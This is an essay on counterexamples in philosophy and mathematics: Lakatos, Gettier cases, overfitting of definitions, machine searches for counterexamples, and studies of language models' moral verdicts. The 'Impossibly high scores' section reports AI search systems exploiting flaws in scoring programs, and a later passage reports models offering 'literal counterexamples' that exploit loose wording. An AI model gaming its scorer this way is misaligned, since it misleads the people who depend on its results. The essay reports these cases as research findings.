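A class has just gone through a proof that, for every polyhedron, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pupil then describes a cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside it. The hollow adds another 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so the result is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

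The simplest response is to drop the theorem. Another is to redefine the terms so that the awkward object doesn't count, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. One pupil objects that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra. Another then offers two tetrahedra joined along one edge, for which the sum is 6 − 11 + 8 = 3, and the first pupil has to redefine "polyhedron" again. A philosopher repairs her definition in the same way if she says, only after hearing about Smith, that nobody who reasons from a false belief is justified.

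Exception-barring narrows the claim. The new claim might be that the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or, more cautiously, for all convex ones, which have no dents or holes. Restricting it to convex polyhedra excludes too much, since an L-shaped block isn't convex but still satisfies the formula (12 − 18 + 8 = 2). Excluding only polyhedra with cavities isn't enough, because a square picture frame with mitred corners has no cavity but gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 instead of 2.

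David Hume narrowed one of his principles in this way. He held that every simple idea copies an earlier experience, but then described a man who has seen every shade of blue except one and can still imagine the missing shade. Hume admitted the exception but thought it too unusual to justify changing the general rule. His response is reasonable if the principle is a generalisation about how minds usually work, but it would not save a definition, which allows no exceptions.

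Lakatos himself prefers lemma-incorporation, in which the class looks for the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks. The proof begins by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. This is impossible with the hollow cube, because removing an outer face leaves the surface of the hollow as a separate piece. The class therefore restricts the theorem to polyhedra that can be stretched flat after a face is removed. Unlike a list of exceptions, this condition explains why the hollow cube fails. It also excludes the picture frame, which nobody had in mind when examining the hollow cube.

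Philosophers don't usually prove their definitions, but they often have reasons for the conditions. Epistemologists included justification to exclude lucky guesses, and Smith's case shows that justification doesn't exclude every kind of luck. Requiring that the belief not be true by luck therefore addresses what went wrong. This repair should also deal with the stopped clock and the mirage, though it needs an account of luck. Merely forbidding reasoning from a false belief excludes Smith, but it also excludes the usher who miscounts the hall and still knows there are enough chairs.

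In mathematics nobody can answer a counterexample by saying that 16 − 24 + 12 is 2, but a philosopher can reject the verdict on a case, and can sometimes deny that the case is possible. Rejecting the verdict is the more serious option. *Must Hypothetical Counterexamples Be Possible?* argues that there is no theoretical reason to require that counterexamples be possible. For an ordinary definition there is a reason, since someone who claims only that the conditions hold in every possible case makes no claim about impossible ones.

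### Letting a theory overrule a verdict

Moral philosophers don't always abandon a theory when a counterexample succeeds. Utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, implies that it could be right to punish an innocent person. Most people judge that this would be wrong, yet few philosophers think the case is immediately fatal to the theory. Weatherson asks why epistemologists treat the justified-true-belief account so much more harshly, and concludes that it is usually the epistemologists who are mistaken.

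He proposes four tests for a philosophical theory. It should respect most of our verdicts, especially the strong ones; have no unacceptable theoretical consequences; explain one important notion in terms of others; and be simple. A theory that fails the first test badly is false, but one that fails it in a few cases may still be the best available, particularly if we can explain why our verdicts in those cases are wrong.

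Gilbert Ryle, for instance, thought that everyday acts such as scratching your head are neither voluntary nor involuntary, because it sounds odd to call them either. Paul Grice explained that it sounds odd because we don't usually mention that an act was voluntary unless we have a reason to, such as suspecting that it was wrong. So scratching your head can be voluntary even though it is odd to say so, and we can keep a simple account of what "voluntary" means.

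Weatherson uses David Lewis's theory of meaning to answer the objection that a person who says Smith knows is just using the word "know" differently. On Lewis's theory, a word stands for whatever property best combines fitting our use of the word with being natural, meaning roughly that its instances have something important in common. People who called whales fish were wrong about whales, rather than correct in their own sense of "fish", because the natural group closest to their use of the word left whales out. Likewise, if justified true belief is the most natural property close to our use of "know", we are wrong to say that Smith doesn't know.

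Weatherson also gives a reason to expect some error in our verdicts about knowledge. Many people find all of these claims plausible:

- two people with the same evidence know the same things;
- we know many things about the world around us;
- some victims of massive deception have the same evidence as we do;
- whatever anyone knows is true.

But if I know there is a table in front of me, then a deceived person with my evidence also knows there is a table in front of him, even though there isn't one. So at least one of the four claims is false, and no definition can be consistent with all of them.

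Weatherson concludes from this only that it is possible we should overrule the verdict on Smith, and he thinks it "perhaps not likely" that we should. He ends with a reply from Peter Klein that he finds compelling, at least at first sight. Klein suggests that justified true beliefs fall into two unrelated groups. In one, the belief's truth and its justification are connected, and in the other they coincide by accident. If so, justified true belief isn't a natural category, and overruling the verdict would gain us nothing. Klein's reply is strong because it argues from Weatherson's own premises and gives a reason for trusting the verdict instead of repeating it. Weatherson notes that few of the many later counterexamples to theories of knowledge could support a similar argument.

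### Fitting a definition to every verdict

Williamson also thinks philosophers defer too much to verdicts, but his main concern is the repairs they make afterwards. He accuses them of overfitting, which in science means complicating a model until it matches every measurement, including the wrong ones. Daniel Greco, in *Biting Bullets*, gives the example of a biologist with 100 records of plant growth. A model with 100 adjustable numbers can match them all perfectly and still predict the next plant's growth badly.

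A smaller example shows how much harm one error can do. Suppose that *y* always equals *x*, but someone measures *y* at *x* = 0, 1, 2 and 3 and gets 0, 1, 2 and 4. The last measurement is wrong. The cubic curve

y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)/6

passes through all four points, and it predicts that *y* will be 130 when *x* is 10. The best-fitting straight line misses every point, but it predicts 12.8, which is much closer to the true value of 10. A looser fit also makes a bad measurement easier to notice, whereas a curve that passes through every point gives no sign that anything is wrong.

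Philosophers who repair definitions tend to add a condition with "and" when a definition is too broad, and an alternative with "or" when it is too narrow. Williamson compares the result to the extra circles that Ptolemy's followers added to their astronomy whenever a planet was not where they had predicted. Philosophers soon found counterexamples to each new definition of knowledge. The definitions also became so complicated that ordinary speakers, who use "know" without effort, could hardly understand them.

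When there are many cases, at least one verdict is likely to be wrong even if each is very reliable. Suppose epistemologists have sixty standard cases and each verdict is 98% likely to be right, independently of the others. The chance that all sixty are right is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. A definition that fits all sixty verdicts is therefore probably false.

Williamson rejects the justified-true-belief account despite its simplicity. He argues that to explain away the verdict on Smith, a defender would have to identify the mental rule of thumb that misleads us, show independently that we use it, show that it produces this verdict, and explain why "know" nevertheless refers to justified true belief. He knows of no promising attempt to do any of this.

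Williamson also has objections to the account that don't rely on Gettier cases. We say that a young child knows where something is without asking whether the child's belief is justified. And in simple formal models, the account implies that a person knows exactly the propositions of the form "A or B" where A is true and the person justifiably believes B, even if A and B are unrelated. In Gettier's second case, for example, the proposition is true because Brown is in Barcelona, but Smith is justified in believing it because of his evidence about Jones's Ford. Williamson suspects that knowledge has no correct definition of the kind philosophers were looking for. If he is right, philosophers were right to drop the account but should not have kept trying to repair it.

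One difficulty for Williamson is that a definition may be complicated because the concept is. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Williamson “the bullet-biter”* (2025) argues that a theory of a word's meaning should explain how speakers consistently use it, not dismiss that use as a mistake. This objection is strong if the definition is meant to describe how we use a word, but weaker if it is about something that exists independently of our use. Another commenter suggests that when a simple theory has counterexamples and the complicated ones look bad, we needn't accept any of them yet.

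It is also hard to say when a definition has become too complicated. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, asks why philosophers are entitled to prefer simple theories. Avoiding overfitting is one good reason, but it doesn't tell us how to measure simplicity. Williamson admits that counting adjustable parameters is only a rough guide, because a wave with three parameters can fit almost any data if it oscillates fast enough. In his *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, he accepts that overfitting comes in degrees. Some complications are also worth having. When Saul Kripke added possible worlds to the models that logicians used for necessity, the result soon proved useful in linguistics and computer science too.

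A more practical test is to try a repaired definition on cases that played no part in the repair. Greco mentions that statisticians often set aside some of their data for this purpose. Philosophers could do the same by collecting verdicts on twenty cases, showing only ten of them to the person who repairs the definition, and using the other ten as a test. If the repair fits the first ten but fails on many of the others, it probably just restates the first ten verdicts. The test could still miss a mistake that affects all twenty verdicts in the same way, because the mistake would look like a real pattern.

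### How far one verdict should lower confidence

We can work out how much a contrary verdict should matter. Suppose that a judge is right about 90% of cases, whichever way the truth lies, and let *p* be our confidence, before hearing the verdict, that the theory is right about a particular case. If the theory is right, the chance of a contrary verdict is 0.1. If it is wrong, the chance is 0.9. By Bayes' theorem, our confidence after a contrary verdict should be

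0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)).

If we started at 70%, this is 0.07/0.34, or about 21%, so we should think the theory is probably wrong. If we started at 95%, it is 0.095/0.14, or about 68%, so we should still think the theory is probably right and the judge probably mistaken. One person can therefore reasonably give up a theory and another keep it after the same verdict from the same judge.

These figures concern a single case. A definition that is right about Smith may still be wrong about someone else, so we should be less confident that the whole definition is correct.

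High initial confidence in an analysis also needs support from the right kind of case. By 1963 the justified-true-belief account had a good record on plain knowledge, plain ignorance and lucky guesses. That record is little evidence about how the account handles a justified belief that turns out true by accident, which is where a critic would expect it to fail. Someone who was 95% confident in the account's verdicts on ordinary cases therefore had no good reason to be 95% confident in its verdict on the Smith case.

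More judges can settle the matter if they err independently. A second contrary verdict lowers our confidence from 68% to about 19%, and a third lowers it to about 2.5%. If all three judges make the same mistakes, however, our confidence should stay at 68% after the second and third verdicts.

People share some mistakes. Williamson argues that we all use the rule of thumb that small changes don't matter, which works well most of the time. The rule leads nearly everyone to agree that losing one hair never makes a man bald. But if that were true, a man with a full head of hair could lose it all, one hair at a time, without ever becoming bald.

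Suppose one case in twenty misleads nearly everyone in this way, and a large panel's majority is right about all the others. The majority is then right 95% of the time. Someone who was 95% confident in a theory should lower their confidence to 50% after the panel rejects it, and no further, however large the panel. To settle the question, a critic would need a different kind of evidence, such as Klein's argument that justified true beliefs don't form a natural group.

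## Machine search for counterexamples in mathematics

A computer can check that the hollow cube breaks Euler's formula just as well as a person can. It can then try millions of other objects and keep any that break a given rule. Mathematicians have searched for counterexamples with neural networks since at least 2021, and in 2026 they used language models to disprove some famous conjectures (claims that nobody had yet proved or refuted).

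### A graph with two hubs

Wagner (2021), in *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, looked for counterexamples to conjectures about graphs. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines, called edges, that join some of them. One of the conjectures is about two numbers. The matching number μ is the largest number of edges you can pick without any two sharing a vertex. To find the largest eigenvalue λ₁ of a connected graph, write a positive number on each vertex so that, at every vertex, the neighbours' numbers add up to the same multiple of the vertex's own number. That multiple is λ₁. The conjecture was that every connected graph with *n* ≥ 3 vertices satisfies

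λ₁ + μ ≥ √(n − 1) + 1.

In a star, one vertex, the hub, is joined to all the others, and there are no other edges. Any two edges share the hub, so μ = 1. The vector with √(n − 1) at the hub and 1 at every other vertex is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ₁ = √(n − 1). The sum λ₁ + μ for a star is therefore √(n − 1) + 1, and the conjecture says that no connected graph with n vertices has a smaller sum.

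Wagner's program tried graphs with 19 vertices. These have 171 possible edges, so there are about 3 × 10⁵¹ ways to choose which to include, far too many to try one by one. The program instead learns which choices tend to give low sums:

1. It puts the 171 possible edges in a fixed order, so that a string of 171 zeros and ones describes a graph.
2. A small neural network reads the choices made so far and outputs a probability for including the next edge. The program makes a random choice with that probability and continues until the graph is complete.
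3. After generating many graphs, the program computes λ₁ + μ for each.
4. It throws away all but the best few per cent and adjusts the network to make the choices in the remaining graphs more probable.
5. It carries over the very best graphs and starts another round, stopping when a graph scores below √18 + 1.

These adjustments are the network's only source of information about the conjecture. To attack a different conjecture, Wagner only has to change the scoring function.

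The search took about 5,000 rounds, or a few hours on an ordinary PC. The graph it found has two hubs. Each hub has eight leaves (vertices with only one neighbour), and one further vertex is a neighbour of both hubs. Every edge touches a hub, so μ = 2. Now write √10 on each hub, 1 on each leaf and 2 on the vertex in the middle. Each hub's neighbours add up to 8 + 2 = 10, which is √10 times √10. Each leaf's only neighbour has √10, which is √10 times 1, and the middle vertex's neighbours add up to 2√10, which is √10 times 2. So λ₁ = √10, and

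λ₁ + μ = √10 + 2 ≈ 5.16 < 5.24 ≈ √18 + 1.

The conjecture is false, and checking this takes a few lines of arithmetic. Wagner later learned that Stevanović had already disproved it with a graph of 600 vertices.

The conjecture already fails at 18 vertices, although Wagner found no smaller counterexample and wrote that it appears to be true up to that size. If you remove one leaf from the graph above, μ is still 2, and λ₁² is the larger solution of (t − 9)(t − 8) = 1, which is about 9.618. The sum λ₁ + μ is then about 5.101, which is less than √17 + 1, or about 5.123. A search that finds no counterexample is therefore weak evidence that none exists, even when every check is exact.

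### Learning from near misses

Wagner's network could improve because some wrong answers scored better than others, and this helped even when the program didn't find a counterexample. Another conjecture was that a certain sum, computed from the distances between a graph's vertices, is always positive. After a few days, the program's best graph with 30 vertices still had a sum of about 0.4. But nearly all the best graphs had the same structure, a long path with a star near its middle. Wagner enlarged this structure by hand and found a counterexample with 203 vertices, made of a path of 13 vertices and 190 leaves attached next to its midpoint.

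For one problem, none of the scores he tried worked well. He wanted two graphs that have the same eigenvalues (of a matrix built from distances) but differ in another property. Some runs found a suitable pair, but he says this seemed more of a coincidence.

*PatternBoost* (2024) combines a network with a simpler search. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains the method with the problem of drawing as many edges as possible without a triangle. A simple program improves many graphs by adding and removing edges. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, then trains on the best results and generates similar graphs for the program to improve again. With 20 vertices, the best possible graph has 100 edges, which join every vertex in one group of ten to every vertex in the other. A program that changes one edge at a time can get stuck before reaching this graph, but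 a network trained on many good attempts may learn the division into groups. PatternBoost disproved a conjecture that had stood for 30 years.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve search for programs that build mathematical objects. A language model writes variations on the best programs so far, and a scoring program runs each one and measures the result. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain that many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions as code, while the messy ones on which a search gets stuck often don't. FunSearch needed millions of samples from a language model and evolved functions of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and can rewrite hundreds of lines.

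AlphaEvolve usually evolves search programs. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of fast attempts.

Georgiev and colleagues, including Wagner and Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the rest. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months, but that the team needed only a day or two for each, often on problems outside its own fields.

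Each improvement on a record is a counterexample to the claim that the record was the best possible. For one inequality, mathematicians once conjectured that the best constant was π/2, or about 1.571. Others had already found functions that lowered the upper bound on this constant to 1.510, and AlphaEvolve lowered it to 1.503.

A smooth score often helped. In one problem, the aim was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than counting the pairs that touch, because counting gives two cylinders that nearly touch the same score as two that are far apart.

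### Impossibly high scores

A search that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep answers that exploit mistakes in the scoring program. Georgiev and colleagues saw this repeatedly and call it a "cheating phenomenon". In the first problem they tried, they wanted a function that made certain integrals large, which their scoring program estimated numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score.

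Suppose, for example, that a program estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 by averaging its height at 100 points. A curve that is zero everywhere except for a very narrow spike of height 1,000 at each of those points has almost no area under it, but the program's estimate is 1,000. The team says it would now consider only step functions with steps of a fixed width, which rules out narrow spikes.

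Checking a condition only at selected points causes the same problem. If a function must be positive everywhere but the program tests it at only a thousand points, the search may find a function that is negative between them. Some of the scoring programs also queried cheap language models, and AlphaEvolve exploited the models' unreliable answers.

A November 2025 blog post by Tao gives an example from geometry. The team wanted a polygon in which each vertex is equally far from four others, but its scoring program accepted distances that were only approximately equal. Such a program will accept four points almost on top of one another, since their distances from any other point are nearly the same.

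Approximate scoring is safe if someone proves that the error doesn't matter. One of the 67 problems is to find the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The scoring program added a penalty for each overlapping pair, equal to the amount of overlap. Once the total fell below about 10⁻²⁰, a simple mathematical argument could turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. AlphaEvolve used this method to raise the largest number known to be possible in eleven dimensions from 592 to 593.

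Mathematicians can also catch some exploits by comparing scores with proven bounds. In the integral problem, others had already proved that the true value is at most 0.411, so any higher score had to be wrong.

### Which disproofs of 2026 are confirmed

The best-confirmed case is the Jacobian conjecture of 1939. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero, another polynomial map undoes it. In two dimensions, this determinant measures how much the map stretches areas near each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it.

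On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and at the AI company Anthropic, posted a three-dimensional polynomial map that refutes the Jacobian conjecture. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. According to a press report on the website Human Progress, the counterexample is 216 characters long. To check such a map, you compute its nine partial derivatives, combine them into the determinant and confirm that everything except a constant cancels. You then have to show that no polynomial map undoes it, and finding two points that it sends to the same place is enough.

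Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map with the proof checker Isabelle. By their dating, other verifications, including some in the proof checker Lean, appeared on the day of the announcement. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians have also confirmed the result.

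Some counterexamples are single numbers. *OEIS Open* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. One conjecture, by Zhi-Wei Sun, concerns writing a number as the sum of two squares and two numbers, possibly equal, from the list 1, 3, 10, 35, 126 and so on. It fails for 800,322,180. Only 16 numbers on the list are small enough to use, and they form 136 pairs. A program can confirm the counterexample without going through the smaller numbers, by subtracting each pair from 800,322,180 and checking that none of the results is a sum of two squares.

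In the unit distance problem, by contrast, checking a counterexample means checking a proof. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. He conjectured that the number is at most n^(1+o(1)), which means that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number is below *n* to that power once *n* is large enough. No single arrangement of points can refute this, because the conjecture concerns what happens as *n* grows. A disproof has to describe infinitely many arrangements and prove how many unit distances they contain.

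On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Mathematicians discussed the result in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). One of them, Thomas Bloom, had included the problem in a list of the top ten Erdős problems a month before the announcement. He says the AI has unambiguously solved it, but he was a little less surprised when he learned that the solution was a counterexample. He would have found a proof "truly incredible". The construction is a natural but difficult generalisation of one that Erdős had used. Erdős often said he believed the conjecture, which probably discouraged people from trying to refute it.

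Some other disproofs have been checked mainly by the people who present them. *Short proofs in combinatorics, probability and number theory II* (2026) contains an internal OpenAI model's answers to five questions from Erdős, and at least two are disproofs. The mathematicians who wrote the paper verified the solutions themselves. They also gave each problem to ChatGPT-5.4 Pro five times, and it solved one of the problems in all five attempts.

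OpenAI's latest results vary more in how well they have been checked. On 6 October 2026 it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 127 solved problems with code that guarantees the logic, or about a third of the 372. By either count, most results have no formal check yet. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted hasn't endorsed them, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

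These manuscripts seem to include at least one major disproof. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) relays a summary in which one result disproves Hadwiger's conjecture about graph colouring, but this is only a claim so far. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and has published no data on the ones it failed to solve, so we can't tell from the successes how hard a problem has to be before the model usually fails.

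### Counterexamples on request

*Can Language Models Falsify?* tested how well models handle typical requests for counterexamples, which famous successes don't show. It used faulty programs that people had submitted to the programming contest site Codeforces, and the model had to find an input on which the program gives the wrong answer. For example, a program meant to return the largest number in a list might start with 0 and replace it whenever it sees a larger number. It gives the right answer for most lists, but for the list −3, −1 it returns 0 instead of −1. To check a proposed input, you run the faulty program and compare its output with the correct answer. The models often failed to find such an input, even when they had a correct program to compare with.

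*One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known!* (2025) introduced CounterMATH, a set of 1,216 university-level problems that require reasoning with counterexamples. Models did poorly, especially in topology and real analysis. A model the researchers trained on only 1,025 examples did much better than the comparison models, so the poor results may have been partly due to a lack of such training.

Both studies date from February 2025, and later models are clearly better. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers. They tried OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on all of them, then GPT-5.6 Sol Pro on the unresolved ones, and then GPT-6 Astra Pro on those still unresolved. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 conjectures and proofs of 55. An attempt typically cost between about 40 cents and $1.70.

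A fresh copy of the same model reviewed each proposed solution, and 84% passed. No expert checked the solutions, and a model may miss a mistake it would have made itself. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a rate of newly solved problems.

Their study also shows that a correct counterexample can fail to refute the intended claim. The model's proposals included the group with only one element and a graph with a single vertex, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". The reviewing models judged that many of the counterexamples from the first two rounds exploited imprecise wording, although the instructions had asked for the meaning the authors intended. About 60% of the counterexamples that passed review in those rounds were ones a specialist would have on a standard list of things to try. The last round produced only six counterexamples, but the reviewing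 model judged that five required a non-obvious choice.

The conjecture about λ₁ + μ covers only graphs with at least three vertices. Without that condition, a single vertex would refute it, since λ₁ and μ would both be 0 and the conjectured lower bound, √0 + 1, would be 1. Mathematicians wouldn't learn much from that counterexample, because the obvious repair is to add the condition. They often leave such conditions out of a conjecture because the conditions appear elsewhere in the paper or are clear to specialists. Jenne and colleagues used a model to collect the missing context for each conjecture, but another model often labeled the result incomplete.

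### What a philosophical definition lacks

A search like Wagner's works because mathematicians have fixed the meanings of the terms, and a program can both check whether an object is a counterexample and score failed attempts by how close they come to being one.

Philosophers could find a rough substitute for the score. In a search for stories in which someone has a justified true belief without knowledge, each story's score could be the share of readers who deny that the character knows. But readers may deny this for reasons other than luck, as most did with Emma's diamond even when the shop had no fakes. The search might then produce stories about people who are bad at recognising things, unless it compared each story with a matched version without the luck. A search also doesn't need near misses if a language model is good enough at proposing whole cases, and checking a finished counterexample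 doesn't require them.

Both sides of the inequality in Wagner's conjecture have exact definitions. An epistemologist who proposes a definition of knowledge can fix its wording and say in detail what she means by "justified". But she can't also fix what "knowledge" means by adopting a definition, because she is still trying to find the right one. If she adopted her own proposal, no case could count against it, and if she adopted a rival, a conflict with her proposal would show only that the two definitions differ.

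A philosophical definition most clearly lacks a decidable property, meaning one for which some procedure gives the right yes-or-no answer in every case in a finite number of steps. Procedures exist for computing λ₁ and μ for any finite graph, and for comparing a faulty program's output with the correct output. When a finite calculation isn't enough, as with the unit distance problem, mathematicians can write a proof, and a proof checker can verify it if it is in a formal language. Philosophers have no procedure for deciding whether Smith knows about the coins, and no agreed axioms from which to prove that he doesn't. A program that searched for Gettier cases would therefore have to get each verdict from a person or a language model.

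## How language models' verdicts compare with people's

Asking a language model about a case costs far less than recruiting a panel of people. Researchers have given models and people the same thought experiments to see whether their verdicts match. Most of these studies used moral dilemmas, and comparisons on Gettier cases or personal identity are hard to find.

### A preference for doing nothing

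*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models with people on realistic dilemmas. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes the first study, in which GPT-4, Llama 3, Claude 3 and a representative US sample of 285 people judged the same 22 dilemmas. Some prompts asked the model for advice, and others asked it to answer as a research participant would.

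People tend to judge harm from inaction less severely than harm from action, which psychologists call omission bias. The models showed this bias more strongly than the people did, and Cheung and colleagues found the same in a second study with 490 people. They also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias the people didn't have. These models' decisions could therefore depend on how the question was phrased, even when the physical action was the same.

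These two biases are easy to confuse. If you ask whether a doctor should intervene, "no" favours inaction, but if you ask whether she should hold back, "no" favours action. Researchers have to ask both questions to tell the biases apart. *OMIT the Action* (2026) aims to measure omission bias independently of how the question is framed.

A judge with a strong omission bias, which favours inaction, would treat some moral principles unfairly. It would be too quick to reject the principle that you should always do whatever saves the most lives, because it would readily agree that pushing a man in front of a trolley to save others is wrong. It would also be too slow to accept a counterexample to "never harm one person to save others", because that requires a case in which acting is right.

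### How the form of a question changes the answer

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' verdicts. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral verdicts could not be upheld.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) identified which features of a question have this effect. A model that answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" gives a favourable verdict, uses the word "yes" and may be choosing the option printed first. Huang varied these three factors separately in about 1.35 million trials, covering twenty dilemmas and ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models at different levels of reasoning.

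Suppose that one option in a dilemma is to break a moral rule for the greater good. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses this option when it has to say "yes" to do so, and p₋ the probability when it has to say "no", as in reply to "Do you oppose this?" Huang calculates two numbers:

b = p₊ − p₋
z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

Here b is the pull of the word, and z is the model's leaning once that pull cancels out. If p₊ is 0.3 and p₋ is 0.9, then b is −0.6, a strong pull towards "no", and z is 0.2, a slight leaning towards breaking the rule. Someone who asked only "Do you approve?" would conclude that the model opposed breaking the rule.

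With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a total bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, with −0.70 towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards the option printed last. Huang flags this estimate because some of the planned data were missing. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed nearly unbiased at −0.08, but when Huang used neutral labels and balanced their order, it had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. If a developer asked a model with this bias "Is this a genuine counterexample?", it would accept too many proposed counterexamples.

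All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one statistically significant bias, although Huang tested so many that some of the small ones may be due to chance. More reasoning often reduced the biases, and Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had only small ones. The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided, and nearly disappeared where it leaned firmly one way. Similarly, the order in which people saw the cases affected their verdicts on Truetemp more than their verdicts on clear cases.

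Huang's remedy is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model classify the statement. The models took a side in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. Two classifiers from different model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and never assigned the same reply to opposite sides. For a developer, this is an easy improvement on asking for a yes or no, and it also lets the model give its reasons.

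### High correlations and uniform answers

Correlations between models' and people's moral ratings are often very high. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's on 464 scenarios. But a correlation measures only how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. For example, people might rate four acts at −3, −1, 1 and 3, where negative numbers mean wrong, while a model rates them at 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The correlation would be 1, even though the model gave positive ratings to two acts that people rated as wrong.

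*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) cites a study in which models' and people's average ratings correlated almost perfectly, although the models differed from people on most scenarios and used a much narrower range of the scale. In its own experiment, on whistleblowers, the models broadly reproduced people's overall judgments but rated the whistleblowers' motives as kinder and less hostile than people did. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) extends this work to newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. A tendency to assume good motives would matter when testing a definition of lying, because the verdict may depend on whether the speaker meant to deceive.

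A single model's verdicts also vary much less than verdicts from different people. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models in 107 languages on 460 scenarios from a variant of the trolley problem, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two groups. They compared the results with 40 million human answers from an earlier online experiment, the Moral Machine. For each of six features, such as age or species, they calculated how often the model spared one kind of character over another, for example people over pets. They then measured the distance between the model's six proportions and people's, which can be at most √6, or about 2.45.

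Only three models, all versions of Llama, came within 0.6 of the human figures. GPT-4o Mini was the furthest away, mainly because its preferences were close to all-or-nothing. For example, it spared people over animals every time. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) had also found earlier models more uncompromising than people.

A model can be far from people on this measure and still be a good judge if it only has to give one verdict per case. If 80% of people would spare the humans in each scenario, a model that always spares them gives the majority's verdict every time, even though its proportion differs from theirs by 0.2. The difference matters when a developer uses one model's repeated answers to measure how much people agree. About 60% of people say that Darrel knows he is looking at a squirrel when lookalikes surround it. If a model says so a hundred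 times out of a hundred, the developer will wrongly conclude that people agree about the case.

### One verdict in every language?

The models' answers in the trolley study also varied by language. Llama 3.1 70B was 0.38 away from the human figures in Chinese and 0.68 in Spanish, and it gave more weight to animals in a group of languages that included Georgian and Filipino. Most models did no worse in languages with fewer speakers. Some of the variation may come from the translations, which Jin and colleagues made with Google Translate and only partly checked.

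A model whose verdicts differ between languages isn't necessarily making a mistake. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, point out that words in different languages may express slightly different concepts. Where they do, a model can't both give the same verdict in every language and follow each language's own concept. The Bengali word *jáná*, for example, may not always separate knowing from believing, so a model that denied in English that Smith knows, but said in Bengali that he does, might be using both words correctly. A developer testing a definition of knowledge therefore has to decide which language's word it defines.

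### Belief, intention and Newcomb's problem

To judge a Gettier case, a model has to separate what a character believes from what is true. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) describes failures on a much simpler task. When a user states a belief and asks whether he believes it, the model checks whether the belief is true instead of answering. A model that made this mistake in the ten-coins case might deny that Smith believes Jones will get the job. It would then miss why Smith is justified in believing what he deduces from it.

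Researchers have compared models' causal and moral judgments with people's since at least *MoCa* (2023). The best-known finding about people's judgments of intentional action is the Knobe effect. A company chairman who doesn't care about the environment either way approves a plan that he knows will harm it, and most people say that he harmed it intentionally. If the plan will help the environment instead, most people say that he did not help it intentionally. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) studies moral biases of this kind inside models.

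The title treats the effect as a bias, but some philosophers think it is part of our concept of intentional action. If they are right, a judge should reproduce the effect, or it will wrongly reject counterexamples to a definition that treats the two chairmen alike. If the effect is an error, a judge that reproduces it will wrongly accept the same cases as counterexamples. We can't determine which view is right by checking whether the judge's answers match people's.

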